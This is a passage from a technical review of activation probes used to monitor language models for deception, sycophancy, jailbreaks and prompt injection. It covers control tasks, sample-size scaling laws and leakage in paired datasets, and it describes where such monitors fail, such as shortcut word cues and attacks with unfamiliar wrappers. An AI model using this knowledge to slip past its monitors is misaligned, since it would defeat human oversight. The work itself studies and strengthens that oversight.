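| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for random labels than for real ones, but the random labels had a much longer description length. Across ten probe sizes and depths, accuracy ranked the two tasks the wrong way round in eight cases and description length in none. Which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, while description length was consistently shorter for the first.

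A second kind of code gave similar results. It directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes units that don't shorten the total description. A probe trained on the language model's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It kept 55 and 35 units for real parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random labels, because the real labels followed a simpler rule.

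Description length is a better measure than selectivity for finding out how accessible a property is, but it still depends on the analyst's choices. The total grows with n, and a poor λ lengthens the code for the early blocks, so code lengths are comparable only when the examples, blocks and tuning procedure are the same. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 words. The same fraction of a 200-statement dataset would be less than one statement. A short code also doesn't show that the probe found the intended property. If all the deceptive texts share a format, a probe can achieve a very short code by detecting the format alone.

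### Why the method fails on unique texts

Control tasks measure memorisation because the same words occur in both the training and test data. In most truth and deception datasets, each label belongs to a whole text, and each text occurs once. If an analyst shuffles these labels, nothing the probe memorises in training helps it on the test data. Test accuracy will be about 50% whether the probe is linear or a network with a million units, as the coin-toss argument in an earlier section showed (in small paired datasets it can be lower, as the next section explains). Selectivity is then just accuracy minus about 50 points, so it adds no information about capacity.

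*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on a three-way task, in which the label describes the state of the evidence given to a model, and repeats the training with shuffled labels. Across 13 models of 90 million to 32 billion parameters, accuracy is 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled ones. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the classifier isn't just separating arbitrary classes, but a classifier that could separate any classes would also have scored a third with shuffled labels.

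*Cosine Misleads* (2026) has a similar problem. It gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D as a control, then cross-validates. It treats a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the result isn't an artefact of the type of probe. But because each question has its own random label, the expected control score is 25% for every type of probe, and a selectivity of 25 points means only that accuracy on the real answers is about 50%.

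Textbook descriptions may encourage this use. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning that inputs of the same type must share a label. Hewitt and Liang used this requirement to distinguish their method from earlier work that randomised each example separately.

Shuffling labels can still reveal a leak between training and test data. In the earlier example, where 20 dimensions were selected using the test labels, shuffled labels would have given about 90% accuracy and exposed the mistake. Repeating the shuffle many times also gives a significance test, which assesses whether a result could be due to chance but doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

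Splitting the data so that no word appears in both the training and test sets has the same effect as using unique texts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, splits its data this way and omits control tasks, arguing that the probe can't benefit from memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* does run control tasks on several datasets split this way, where the probe predicts statistics of short word sequences. It scores the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when they are worse than always predicting the average. The control scores were negative, so selectivity was higher than the real score. For example, a real R² of 0.50 and a control R² of −0.10 would give a selectivity of 0.60, with the extra 0.10 coming from the control probe's poor predictions on unfamiliar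 sequences.

Some probes don't have this capacity problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes mean-difference directions from one set of contrasting prompts and applies them unchanged to another. The probe uses no labels from the set on which it is scored, so the analyst can't vary its capacity, and random labels are only one of several possible controls.

### Choosing what to randomise

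A useful control task assigns a random label to each value of a feature that could reveal the true label and whose values recur in both training and test data. This feature is the word in part-of-speech tagging, but in other datasets it may be a token's position, a prompt template or the source of a text.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted the method in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to solve problems step by step, and recorded the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then asked each model for the answer alone and replaced its last activation with one from the reasoning. They labelled the inserted activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

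Their linear probes predicted these labels on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, over 25 tasks. All activations from one question stayed in the same fold, so no probe was trained and tested on parts of the same reasoning. But earlier work had found that activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning.

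Shuffling all the labels would have removed the link between position and success along with everything else. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two more specific controls:

- The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by identifying the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

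| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes could learn arbitrary facts about positions, though not very well. The within-position control is more relevant to the result because it measures how much the true success rates would help. Those rates raise AUROC from 0.5 to only about 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen, so most of the probes' performance comes from telling apart activations at the same position.

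Selectivity can mislead when the real score is low. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, including Qwen on questions about causes, where it was 0.042. The real AUROC was only 0.524, so the control must have scored 0.482. Nearly half of that selectivity arises because the control happened to score slightly below chance. Analysts should report both scores as well as the difference.

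These controls also account only for position. Words recur across questions too, and some words in the reasoning may accompany success more often than others. A control that shuffled labels among occurrences of the same word would test whether the probe relies on this association.

The same principle suggests which control to use for common kinds of data:

| Labels | What recurs in the test data | Useful control |
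|---|---|---|
| One per word | Words | One random label per distinct word |
| One per token of an answer | Positions | Shuffle labels within each position |
| One per text, from several sources | Sources and templates | One random label per source |
| One per text, with no shared structure | Nothing | None; shuffle only to look for leaks |

The control for sources is the check proposed earlier for clustered data. A high score on it doesn't prove that the original probe relied on the source. The control is also coarse when there are few sources. Eight sources can be split evenly between two labels in only 70 ways, including the real labelling and the same labelling with the labels swapped.

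### Linear does not mean low capacity

Researchers often use a linear probe to avoid the capacity problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas describe linear probes as simple enough to read what an activation encodes without learning the task, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar argument. But a linear probe can use anything the model has already computed, including some surprising combinations of features.

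The clearest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. If activations contained only the two features, each along its own direction, the four combinations would form the square from the discussion of Cover's theorem, and no linear probe could separate the true cases from the false ones. With equal numbers of each combination, a linear probe could reach at most 75% accuracy, by predicting "true" whenever at least one feature is present, which is wrong only when both are.

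A 2024 experiment tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, using the statements about cities and their negations from *The Geometry of Truth*. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The experimenter trained linear probes on layer 14 activations at the final full stop and tested them on a random 20% of the statements. The probes predicted with nearly perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although a model has no obvious reason to compute this. Other pairs of unrelated features gave the same result, including whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana".

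A control task wouldn't have revealed anything unusual, because the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is a consistent rule that works on new sentences. The probe would have had both high accuracy and high selectivity. Shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices was a more informative control. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. The XOR was therefore readable in the original model because of something its training had produced, not only because the model had thousands of dimensions.

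The XOR was much less prominent than the two features. The presence of "not" was visible along the first principal component and that of "Alice" along the third, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows one way such a by-product can arise. Newgas trained a small network to compute, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both inputs were active. The network spread each computation over all its neurons. A different weighted sum of the same neurons gives any other logical function of the two inputs, including XOR, although training did not reward computing these other functions. In Newgas's simplified description of the circuit, reading XOR takes coefficients about twice as large overall as reading one of the inputs, so a squared penalty on the coefficients would favour the input over XOR.

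This matters for safety probes because a feature that never varies in the training data can still affect them. For example, an analyst might train a truth probe only on statements about geography. In that dataset, the label "true" is identical to the label "either true or non-geographical, but not both", so the probe may use the directions for both. On other topics, the second label is the opposite of the first, so its direction points the wrong way.

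How much damage this does depends on how salient the two directions are, meaning how far the activations move along them. Take a mean-difference probe and activations with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Truth moves them by 2 units either way:

| Shift along the XOR direction | Accuracy on geography | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 | 99% | 91% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% |

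If the two directions were equally salient, a probe would fail completely whenever an unrelated feature changed. Probes often transfer better than that, so XOR directions are probably weaker in most cases. A plausible reason is that basic features are more useful for predicting text, so a model gains more from representing them strongly. The experiment partly fits this explanation. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on ordinary statements transferred less well to negated ones.

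Salience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A hundred features have 4,950 pairwise XORs, too many to balance a dataset against. A stronger penalty, or PCA with few components, makes a probe rely less on these low-salience directions. The capacity of a linear probe therefore depends on what the model has already computed, as well as on n, d and λ.

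## How probe accuracy grows with the number of labels

A learning curve shows how a probe's score on new data changes with the number of labels, n. Most studies report one point on this curve. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the ranking of two representations can depend on n.

Whitney and colleagues give an example in which each input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. One analyst gets a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, and another gets the raw string. The copy allows 90% accuracy from the start but never more. The raw string is almost useless until the analyst has about d examples, which are enough to work out the hidden subset and get every later label right, so the two learning curves cross. A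 linear probe couldn't solve this task, but the learning curves of linear probes cross too. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a target error and counting the labels needed to reach it.

### Six datasets and two probes

Wu and Wei measured learning curves from 32 labels to a million. They built six datasets of minimal pairs, which are two texts that share everything except the words that decide the label:

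- Truth pairs state a fact from an online knowledge base, once correctly and once with an answer that is true of someone else.
- Sycophancy pairs have a user assert the true or the false version, and the assistant agrees in identical words.
- Policy-violation pairs show the same content with a moderation rule that it breaks or one that it doesn't.
- General-harm pairs match a harmful request with a harmless one, such as printing banknotes and printing stage money.
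- Jailbreak pairs put such requests inside one of 261 wrappers, mostly role-play prompts that push a model to comply.
- Prompt-injection pairs hide them in an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads.

Wu and Wei used 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. For each of ten values of n, Wu and Wei trained probes on three random draws of training examples and tested them on 36,000 examples per dataset.

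Their last-token probe is a penalised logistic regression on one layer's activation at the final token. Their streaming probe, the all-layer probe mentioned earlier, computes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers at every token, smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest as the score for the text. Cunningham and colleagues, who designed it, found that it performed worse with fewer layers. Even with all layers, it needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model.

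### The two scaling laws

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. For the streaming probe on truth, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family to 0.056 on the largest. A power law fits the seven models closely:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. E(N) is the floor that the error approaches as n grows. With fewer labels, the error is about

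E(N, n) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + n√N), with B = 3,400.

The fraction at the end is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels and falls to 1/2 at n = B/√N.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.098 and √N is 2.65. With 100 labels, the fraction is 3,400/3,665 = 0.93, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.93 = 0.47. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

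| Labels | Distance still to cover | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 56% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The near-chance score at 100 labels is therefore no evidence that the model lacks information about truth. The last-token probe would be less misleading, because on the same model it gets halfway to its floor with 99 labels, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.7.

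The formula fits the overall pattern better than it fits any individual model. On the 7B model, the streaming probe's measured error was 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and 0.15 at about 16,000, where the formula gives 0.17 and 0.13. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and sample size, the typical deviation was 0.03 and the largest was 0.115. Giving each model its own halfway point reduces the typical deviation to 0.017. The √N is also an empirical choice. The halfway points scaled with model size to the power −0.51, but the standard error of that exponent was 0.15.

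### Faster learning on larger models

At 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.44 for the 0.5B model and 0.18 for the 72B model, a gap of 0.26. With a million labels, the measured gap was 0.12. More than half of the gap at 1,000 labels therefore arises because the larger model's probe learns faster, and that part disappears with more data. A comparison at one small n can't establish that a property such as evaluation awareness grows with model size, because the larger model's probe may only be learning faster.

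The halfway points that Wu and Wei fitted separately for each model show how much the speed differs:

| Model | d | Labels to halfway, streaming | Labels to halfway, last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 243 | 15 |

The ratio n/d can't explain these differences. The last-token probe reaches its halfway point at n/d = 2 on the smallest model and about 0.002 on the largest (an extrapolation, since the smallest n was 32). The earlier formulas predict slower learning as d grows only if signal strength and noise structure stay the same. Larger models probably separate true from false statements more strongly, or along directions that are easier for a penalised probe to find, and this more than makes up for the extra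 dimensions.

Probe accuracy improves unevenly as labels are added, so the ranking of two models can reverse. With about 4,700 labels, the streaming probe had an error of 0.20 on the 32B model but less than 0.15 on the 14B model. With about 9,900 labels, its error was 0.10 on the 32B model and still above that on the 14B model. Using 10,000 labels instead of 5,000 would therefore change which model appears to represent truth better.

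Even with a million labels, two models are too few to establish a trend. When Wu and Wei fitted the power law to pairs of adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where the negative value means that the larger model was slightly worse. The exponent settled near 0.2 only when the largest model in the comparison had at least ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found a similar trend on a different task, detecting spam emails using probes on Qwen3 models of different sizes. Probes on larger models usually needed fewer examples of spam, most clearly when there were ten or fewer, though some smaller models beat larger ones.

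### Why the better probe changes with n

The streaming probe overtakes the last-token probe at about 9,100 labels on the 32B model. It can use information from other layers and tokens, so its error floor is lower. But it has more coefficients to estimate: 100,352 on the 7B model, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

The two learning curves also have different shapes. To fit the last-token probe, Wu and Wei replaced the fraction in the formula with

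B^g / (B^g + (n√N)^g),

where B = 304 and g = 0.61 for truth on Qwen2.5. The small B means that the error starts to fall early, and a g below 1 means that it then falls more gradually.

With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the streaming probe's. The streaming probe first scored higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, it scored 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The choice of probe therefore matters most when labels are scarce or the model is small.

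In a smaller experiment, Wu and Wei isolated the effect of reading more tokens by comparing a probe on the last token with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens, both using a single layer. Across three models, the last-token probe had the lower error with 100 labels, by 0.03 to 0.07, but the weighted probe had the lower error with 10,000, by 0.025 to 0.046. Replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network, which can compute a more complicated function of the same activation, made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

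Weak regularisation may partly explain the streaming probe's slow start. Wu and Wei tuned the last-token probe over penalties spanning seven orders of magnitude. For the streaming probe, they tried only three small values of weight decay and trained for at least 12,000 steps. A stronger penalty or earlier stopping might improve its accuracy with few labels and move the crossing point to a smaller n.

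Using the laws to choose a probe for a larger model gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases. A fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the streaming probe above that was as successful in 68% of cases.

An analyst with very few labels should also compare any probe with asking the model directly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports that asking is a reasonable baseline when computation isn't limited, and that probes can substantially outperform it given enough training data.

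### Public datasets near the ceiling at 32 labels

On many publicly available safety datasets, probes are so accurate with 32 labels that there is almost no learning curve to measure. Wu and Wei tested 26 of these datasets. On 14 of them, they could also score a classifier that used only counts of words and two-word phrases, while keeping related examples, such as those from one template, on the same side of each split. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

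On the same 14 datasets, the streaming probe on the 7B model had a median AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. By the formula above, its AUROC on the truth pairs would be 0.51 with 32 labels. Its final AUROC on the public datasets was between 0.898 and 1.000, with sample sizes up to about 32,000.

Wu and Wei attribute the early saturation to labels that a classifier can predict from the words alone. Separate experiments by Wang and colleagues support this explanation, since word counts did almost as well as probes. This evidence is only suggestive, because a label that is easy to predict from words can also have a clear representation in the model. Wu and Wei also trained their word classifiers on most of each dataset rather than on 32 examples, so their scores don't show that 32 examples are enough to predict the labels from words alone.

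A dataset is a poor test of probing methods if probe performance saturates with few labels. If 32 labels give an AUROC of 0.95, changing n, λ or the type of probe can raise it by at most 0.05. An analyst might conclude that these choices hardly matter, which would be wrong for a harder property.

Minimal pairs remove most word cues, but not all. While writing the general-harm pairs, Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and tried to balance them. After a final correction, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs. In the truth data, spelling reveals many answers about people's given names, and a classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

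### Few positive examples and many negative ones

The scaling laws assume equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A developer monitoring for rare misbehaviour is more likely to have thousands of normal transcripts and a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this case with 1 to 150 positive examples. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam, using 1,750 negative examples, and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers, using 340. They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers of each class.

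With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The mean-difference probe suggests why the benefit of extra negatives fades. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the squared error in its direction is about d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), which equals the earlier 4d/n when the classes are the same size. Starting from equal classes, adding negatives can at most halve this error, by shrinking the second term towards zero. Suppose the class means are 3 apart and the noise has 141 effective dimensions, as in an earlier example. With 10 positives, going from 10 negatives to 1,750 raises AUROC from 0.85 to 0.91. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,750 raises it only from 0.97 to 0.98, because the direction was already accurate.

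Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making the set ten or twenty times larger reduced performance, especially when there were very few real examples. They suggest that the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. Some of these emails were very similar to each other, so the effective sample size grew much more slowly than the number of examples.

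These results don't show that a handful of examples is enough to train a deception monitor. Spam is an easy concept, and the experimenters kept only emails that the model could already classify correctly when asked. On spam text messages, which were not in the training data, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150.

### Limits of the scaling laws

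The form of the laws holds fairly well across tasks, but the constants vary widely. These are the results for the streaming probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | B | Labels for an error of 0.20 (7B) | Labels for an error of 0.10 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 112 | 96 | 920 |
| Prompt injection | 111 | 250 | 8,200 |
| Sycophancy | 1,326 | 870 | 3,000 |
| Policy violation | 2,388 | 2,600 | 220,000 |
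| Jailbreak | 2,135 | 5,000 | more than 1,000,000 |
| Truth | 3,427 | 6,200 | more than 1,000,000 |

A sample that is more than large enough for detecting harmful requests can be far too small for detecting false statements. B alone is also a poor predictor of how many labels high accuracy requires. B is nearly the same for general harm and prompt injection, but prompt injection needs about nine times as many labels to reach an error of 0.10. The formula was typically off by 0.04 to 0.045 on these two tasks, compared with 0.03 on truth.

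The halfway point also depends on the model family. For truth, the streaming probe's halfway point at 8 billion parameters is about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. An analyst therefore can't use B = 3,400 from Qwen2.5 to plan a probe for another family.

The laws are more useful for planning if the analyst fits them to smaller models from the same family. Wu and Wei predicted the error on the next larger model this way. At the largest n, 72% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Over whole learning curves, only 47% were that close, so small samples are harder to plan for than large ones.

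Wu and Wei's main results come from base models, but companies deploy models that have had further training. They therefore also tested the last-token probe on the truth task with the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, using up to 100,000 labels. In all 56 combinations of model and sample size, the error was lower than the base-model laws predicted, by 0.084 on average. The fitted B fell from 281 to 16, so probes learned much faster on these models. The base-model laws may therefore overstate how many labels a deployed monitor needs, though Wu and Wei didn't test the streaming probe or the other five tasks on these versions.

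The rows in the larger training sets are not all independent. Every sycophancy claim appears in ten formats, so a million labels come from fewer than 72,000 pairs of claims. A million unrelated examples might give a lower error.

The test examples also resemble the training examples. The truth test does measure generalisation, because its relations are absent from training, but its statements have the same short form and come from the same knowledge base. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, the test requests are new, but the wrappers and surrounding documents come from the same collections as in training. The measured floors therefore don't apply to attacks with an unfamiliar wrapper, where the error could be much higher however many labels the analyst collects.

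## Small paired datasets and the way they are split

Many truth and deception datasets consist of contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest. Pairing lets an analyst find a good direction with far fewer texts. But it also makes the rows depend on each other, so they can provide less evidence than the same number of independent rows, and a random split can make the test score much higher or lower than its true value.

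### What pairing removes

Write the activations of a pair as

x⁺ = u + Δ/2 + e⁺ and x⁻ = u − Δ/2 + e⁻.

Here u is whatever the two texts share, such as their topic, Δ is the effect of the property, and e⁺ and e⁻ are what remains. Subtracting one from the other gives Δ + e⁺ − e⁻, so the shared content cancels, as it did for PCA on pairs. A mean-difference probe automatically removes the shared content if both members of every pair are in the training set, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

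In an earlier example, with Δ = 3, d = 5,120 and n = 2,400, the fitted direction was 44 degrees from the true one. If the 2,400 texts form 1,200 pairs and shared content accounts for 90% of the variance, the angle falls to 17 degrees and accuracy rises from 86% to 92%. Achieving the same results without pairing would take 24,000 texts.

This benefit applies only to training. A monitor scores one text at a time, so u returns as noise in each score. If Δ = 1 and the probe has exactly the right direction, it classifies only 69% of single texts correctly, but it picks the positive text from a pair 99% of the time. A paper that reports how often a probe ranks the two texts in a pair correctly is therefore testing it on a much easier task than monitoring.

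Paired examples also make tests more demanding. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that detect whether an AI agent has just read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. In the standard evaluation, the attacks also differ from the harmless cases in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. Simple statistics about the conversation, without any activations, reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this evaluation. When the test includes harmless "clean twins" of the attacks, probes trained in the standard way flag most of the harmless cases.

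Pairing can't remove anything that changes with the label in every pair. If every pair contrasts an instruction to be honest with an instruction to lie, the difference in wording between the two instructions contributes to Δ.

### Counting independent contrasts

Suppose an analyst runs a model on 500 statements, each under the same honest instruction and the same dishonest one. This gives 500 paired differences but only one pair of instructions. Adding statements averages out the peculiarities of individual statements but not those of the two instructions, which remain in the resulting direction.

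With k instruction pairs and m statements under each, the effective number of independent differences is

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the differences that comes from the choice of instruction pair. The table shows n_eff for three ways of collecting 500 differences:

| Instruction pairs × statements | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
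| 1 × 500 | 83 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 × 50 | 336 | 85 | 20 |
| 100 × 5 | 481 | 357 | 167 |

With one instruction pair and ρ = 0.1, even a million statements would provide only as much information as ten independent differences. Published papers rarely report ρ, but Natarajan and colleagues found that the instruction pair explained about 71% of the variance in AUROC, which suggests that ρ can be large.

The relevant sample size depends on the claim. 500 is a fair sample size for claiming that a probe works on new statements under the same two instructions. If the claim is that the probe detects dishonesty however the model came to be dishonest, the sample size is closer to one, because the data include only one pair of instructions.

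### Splits that separate the members of a pair

The earlier argument that a probe scores 50% on random labels depends on the training and test examples being independent. Splitting paired data at random breaks this independence, because many test examples have a partner in the training set.

If a dataset has two rows for each of 500 facts, and a random 80% of the 1,000 rows go into the training set, about 80% of the test rows will have a partner there. Consider a probe that learns nothing about the property and assigns each test row its partner's training label, or a random label if the partner isn't in the training set. If partners share a label, as two paraphrases of one fact do, the probe is right on the 80% of test rows with a partner in training and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is about 90%. If partners have opposite labels, as a statement and its negation do, its accuracy is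 about 10%.

Real probes don't memorise so perfectly, and the size of the effect depends on n and d. Consider a mean-difference probe on activations that contain no information about the label. Let r be the correlation between the activations of two partners, and let the noise have equal variance in every dimension. For test rows with a partner in the training set, accuracy is about

Φ(−r√(d/n) / √(1 − 0.8r)) with opposite labels, and

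Φ(r√(d/n) / √(1 + 0.8r)) with the same label.

The 0.8 is the share of training rows whose partner is also in the training set. With r = 0.5, accuracy over the whole test set is as follows:

| Dimensions | Training rows | Opposite labels | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 2,400 | 24% | 69% |
| 5,120 | 24,000 | 41% | 56% |
| 141 | 2,400 | 45% | 53% |

All of these figures would be 50% if the examples were independent. The distortion is largest when n is below d, as it is for most truth probes, and it shrinks with more data or a lower effective dimension. It also biases the choice of λ. When validation examples have same-label partners in the training set, memorising content raises validation accuracy, so tuning selects a penalty that is too weak. When the partners have opposite labels, tuning selects a penalty that is too strong.

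### Balance within a topic

The same thing happens with larger groups if the labels within them are balanced. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split holds out two. A probe that has learned nothing about truth might still learn which label is more common for India in the training set and predict that label for the test statements.

There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements. In 20 of them (44%), both have the same label. If both are true, the training set has three true and five false statements about India, so the probe wrongly labels both test statements false. If both are false, it wrongly labels them true. In the other 25 ways, the test set has one true and one false statement and the training set has four of each, so the probe gets half right on average. Its expected accuracy is 25/45 × 1/2, or about 28%.

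Larger groups reduce the effect. With 100 statements about India and 20 held out, the same rule scores about 42%. The effect is most extreme when the analyst holds out one example at a time, even if the examples aren't grouped by topic. If a dataset has 50 examples of each class, the training set then always contains 49 examples of the held-out class and 50 of the other, so a classifier that ignores the activations and predicts the more common class is wrong all 100 times.

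### A below-chance result in 2024

The 2024 experiment that found exclusive-ors in LLaMA-2-13B's activations is a public example of probing with a small paired dataset. It used a random 80/20 split of about 1,500 city statements and 1,500 negations, which gave about 2,400 training examples (n), less than half the number of activation dimensions (d). Some probes were well below 50% accurate on the copy of the model with shuffled weights.

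Readers objected that even if the activations contain only noise, a probe trained on enough independent data should at worst learn to predict the more common class. The experimenter suggested that the probe had learned accidental associations between words and truth. For example, if statements containing "India" are mostly true in the training set, and the full dataset is balanced, they must be mostly false in the test set. The experimenter had not realised that splitting a small dataset 80/20 could make the two parts dependent, and agreed that this was enough to explain the low scores.

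A rerun used 10,000 inputs of a different kind, each a passage generated by the model, followed by a likely or unlikely next word, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". No scores fell far below 50% this time. The experimenter regarded this mostly as a sanity check, and it doesn't isolate the cause, because the new dataset was larger and also lacked the paired negations and recurring countries. A cleaner test would repeat the original experiment but keep each statement and its negation on the same side of the train-test split. Each pair contains one true and one false text about the same city and country, so each name would appear equally often in true and false training texts.

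The dependence lowers scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores on the original model. But it may have lowered the score of the shuffled-weights control, because the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" also has opposite values for a statement and its negation.

### The same problem in brain decoding

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings to identify what a person was seeing or hearing. Their datasets also have many dimensions and few examples. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, showed that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validated accuracy can be far below chance. The most common accuracy under these conditions is slightly above chance, which also leads to too many weakly positive findings.

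Their explanation doesn't require pairs. Suppose there are 12 examples per class and each round of cross-validation holds out four. The difference between the class means in the full dataset, D, is a weighted average of the differences in the two parts:

D = (2/3) D_train + (1/3) D_test.

If D is close to zero, D_test must be about −2 × D_train. The classifier learns that one class has higher values, but in the test set the other class has higher values. This happens in every round, so averaging over rounds doesn't remove the effect. In one round of a simulation in a 2016 blog post about the paper, the classifier gets only one of eight test examples right.

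In a dataset drawn at random, such as a brain-imaging dataset, D is close to zero only occasionally, by chance. When the examples are independent and the classes don't differ, the occasional very low scores balance the many slightly high ones, and the average score over many datasets is 50%. In a balanced truth dataset made of statements and their negations, however, D is zero by design for every word that a statement shares with its negation.

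The blog post advises against interpreting a below-chance score as a real inverted effect. It recommends looking for mistakes and increasing statistical power.

Leakage also raised accuracy in a study of brain data. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, classified electrical brain recordings by whether the person was looking at faces or houses. Ten people saw only faces and ten others saw only houses, with 30 recordings each, and recordings from one person could be in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was 82.4%. When the researchers reassigned whole people to two artificial classes, each made up of half face viewers and half house viewers, average accuracy was still 78.5%, so most of the apparent success came from recognising individuals.

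This is the effect inferred earlier from Cover's theorem for clusters of sources. Jamalabadi and colleagues also proved that grouping of this kind inflates the accuracy of linear classifiers. In their simulations, the inflation was greater with fewer groups and more dimensions. The bias was much smaller in a second experiment, on digits and letters, where each group was a single symbol and accuracy on the artificial classes averaged 50.9%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how distinct the groups are.

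### What to hold out

The simplest remedy is to keep each pair, or larger group of related texts, entirely in either the training set or the test set. The same rule applies to the validation set and to every round of cross-validation.

Another remedy is to draw the training and test sets independently. One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested sampling both with replacement from the full dataset, taking 500 training and 100 test statements from each set of 1,500. This removes the forced opposition between the two parts, but about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set. The participant considered this overlap acceptable for checking whether scores still fell below 50%. It would be a poor way to estimate how well a probe works on new text, and newly written statements are better for that purpose.

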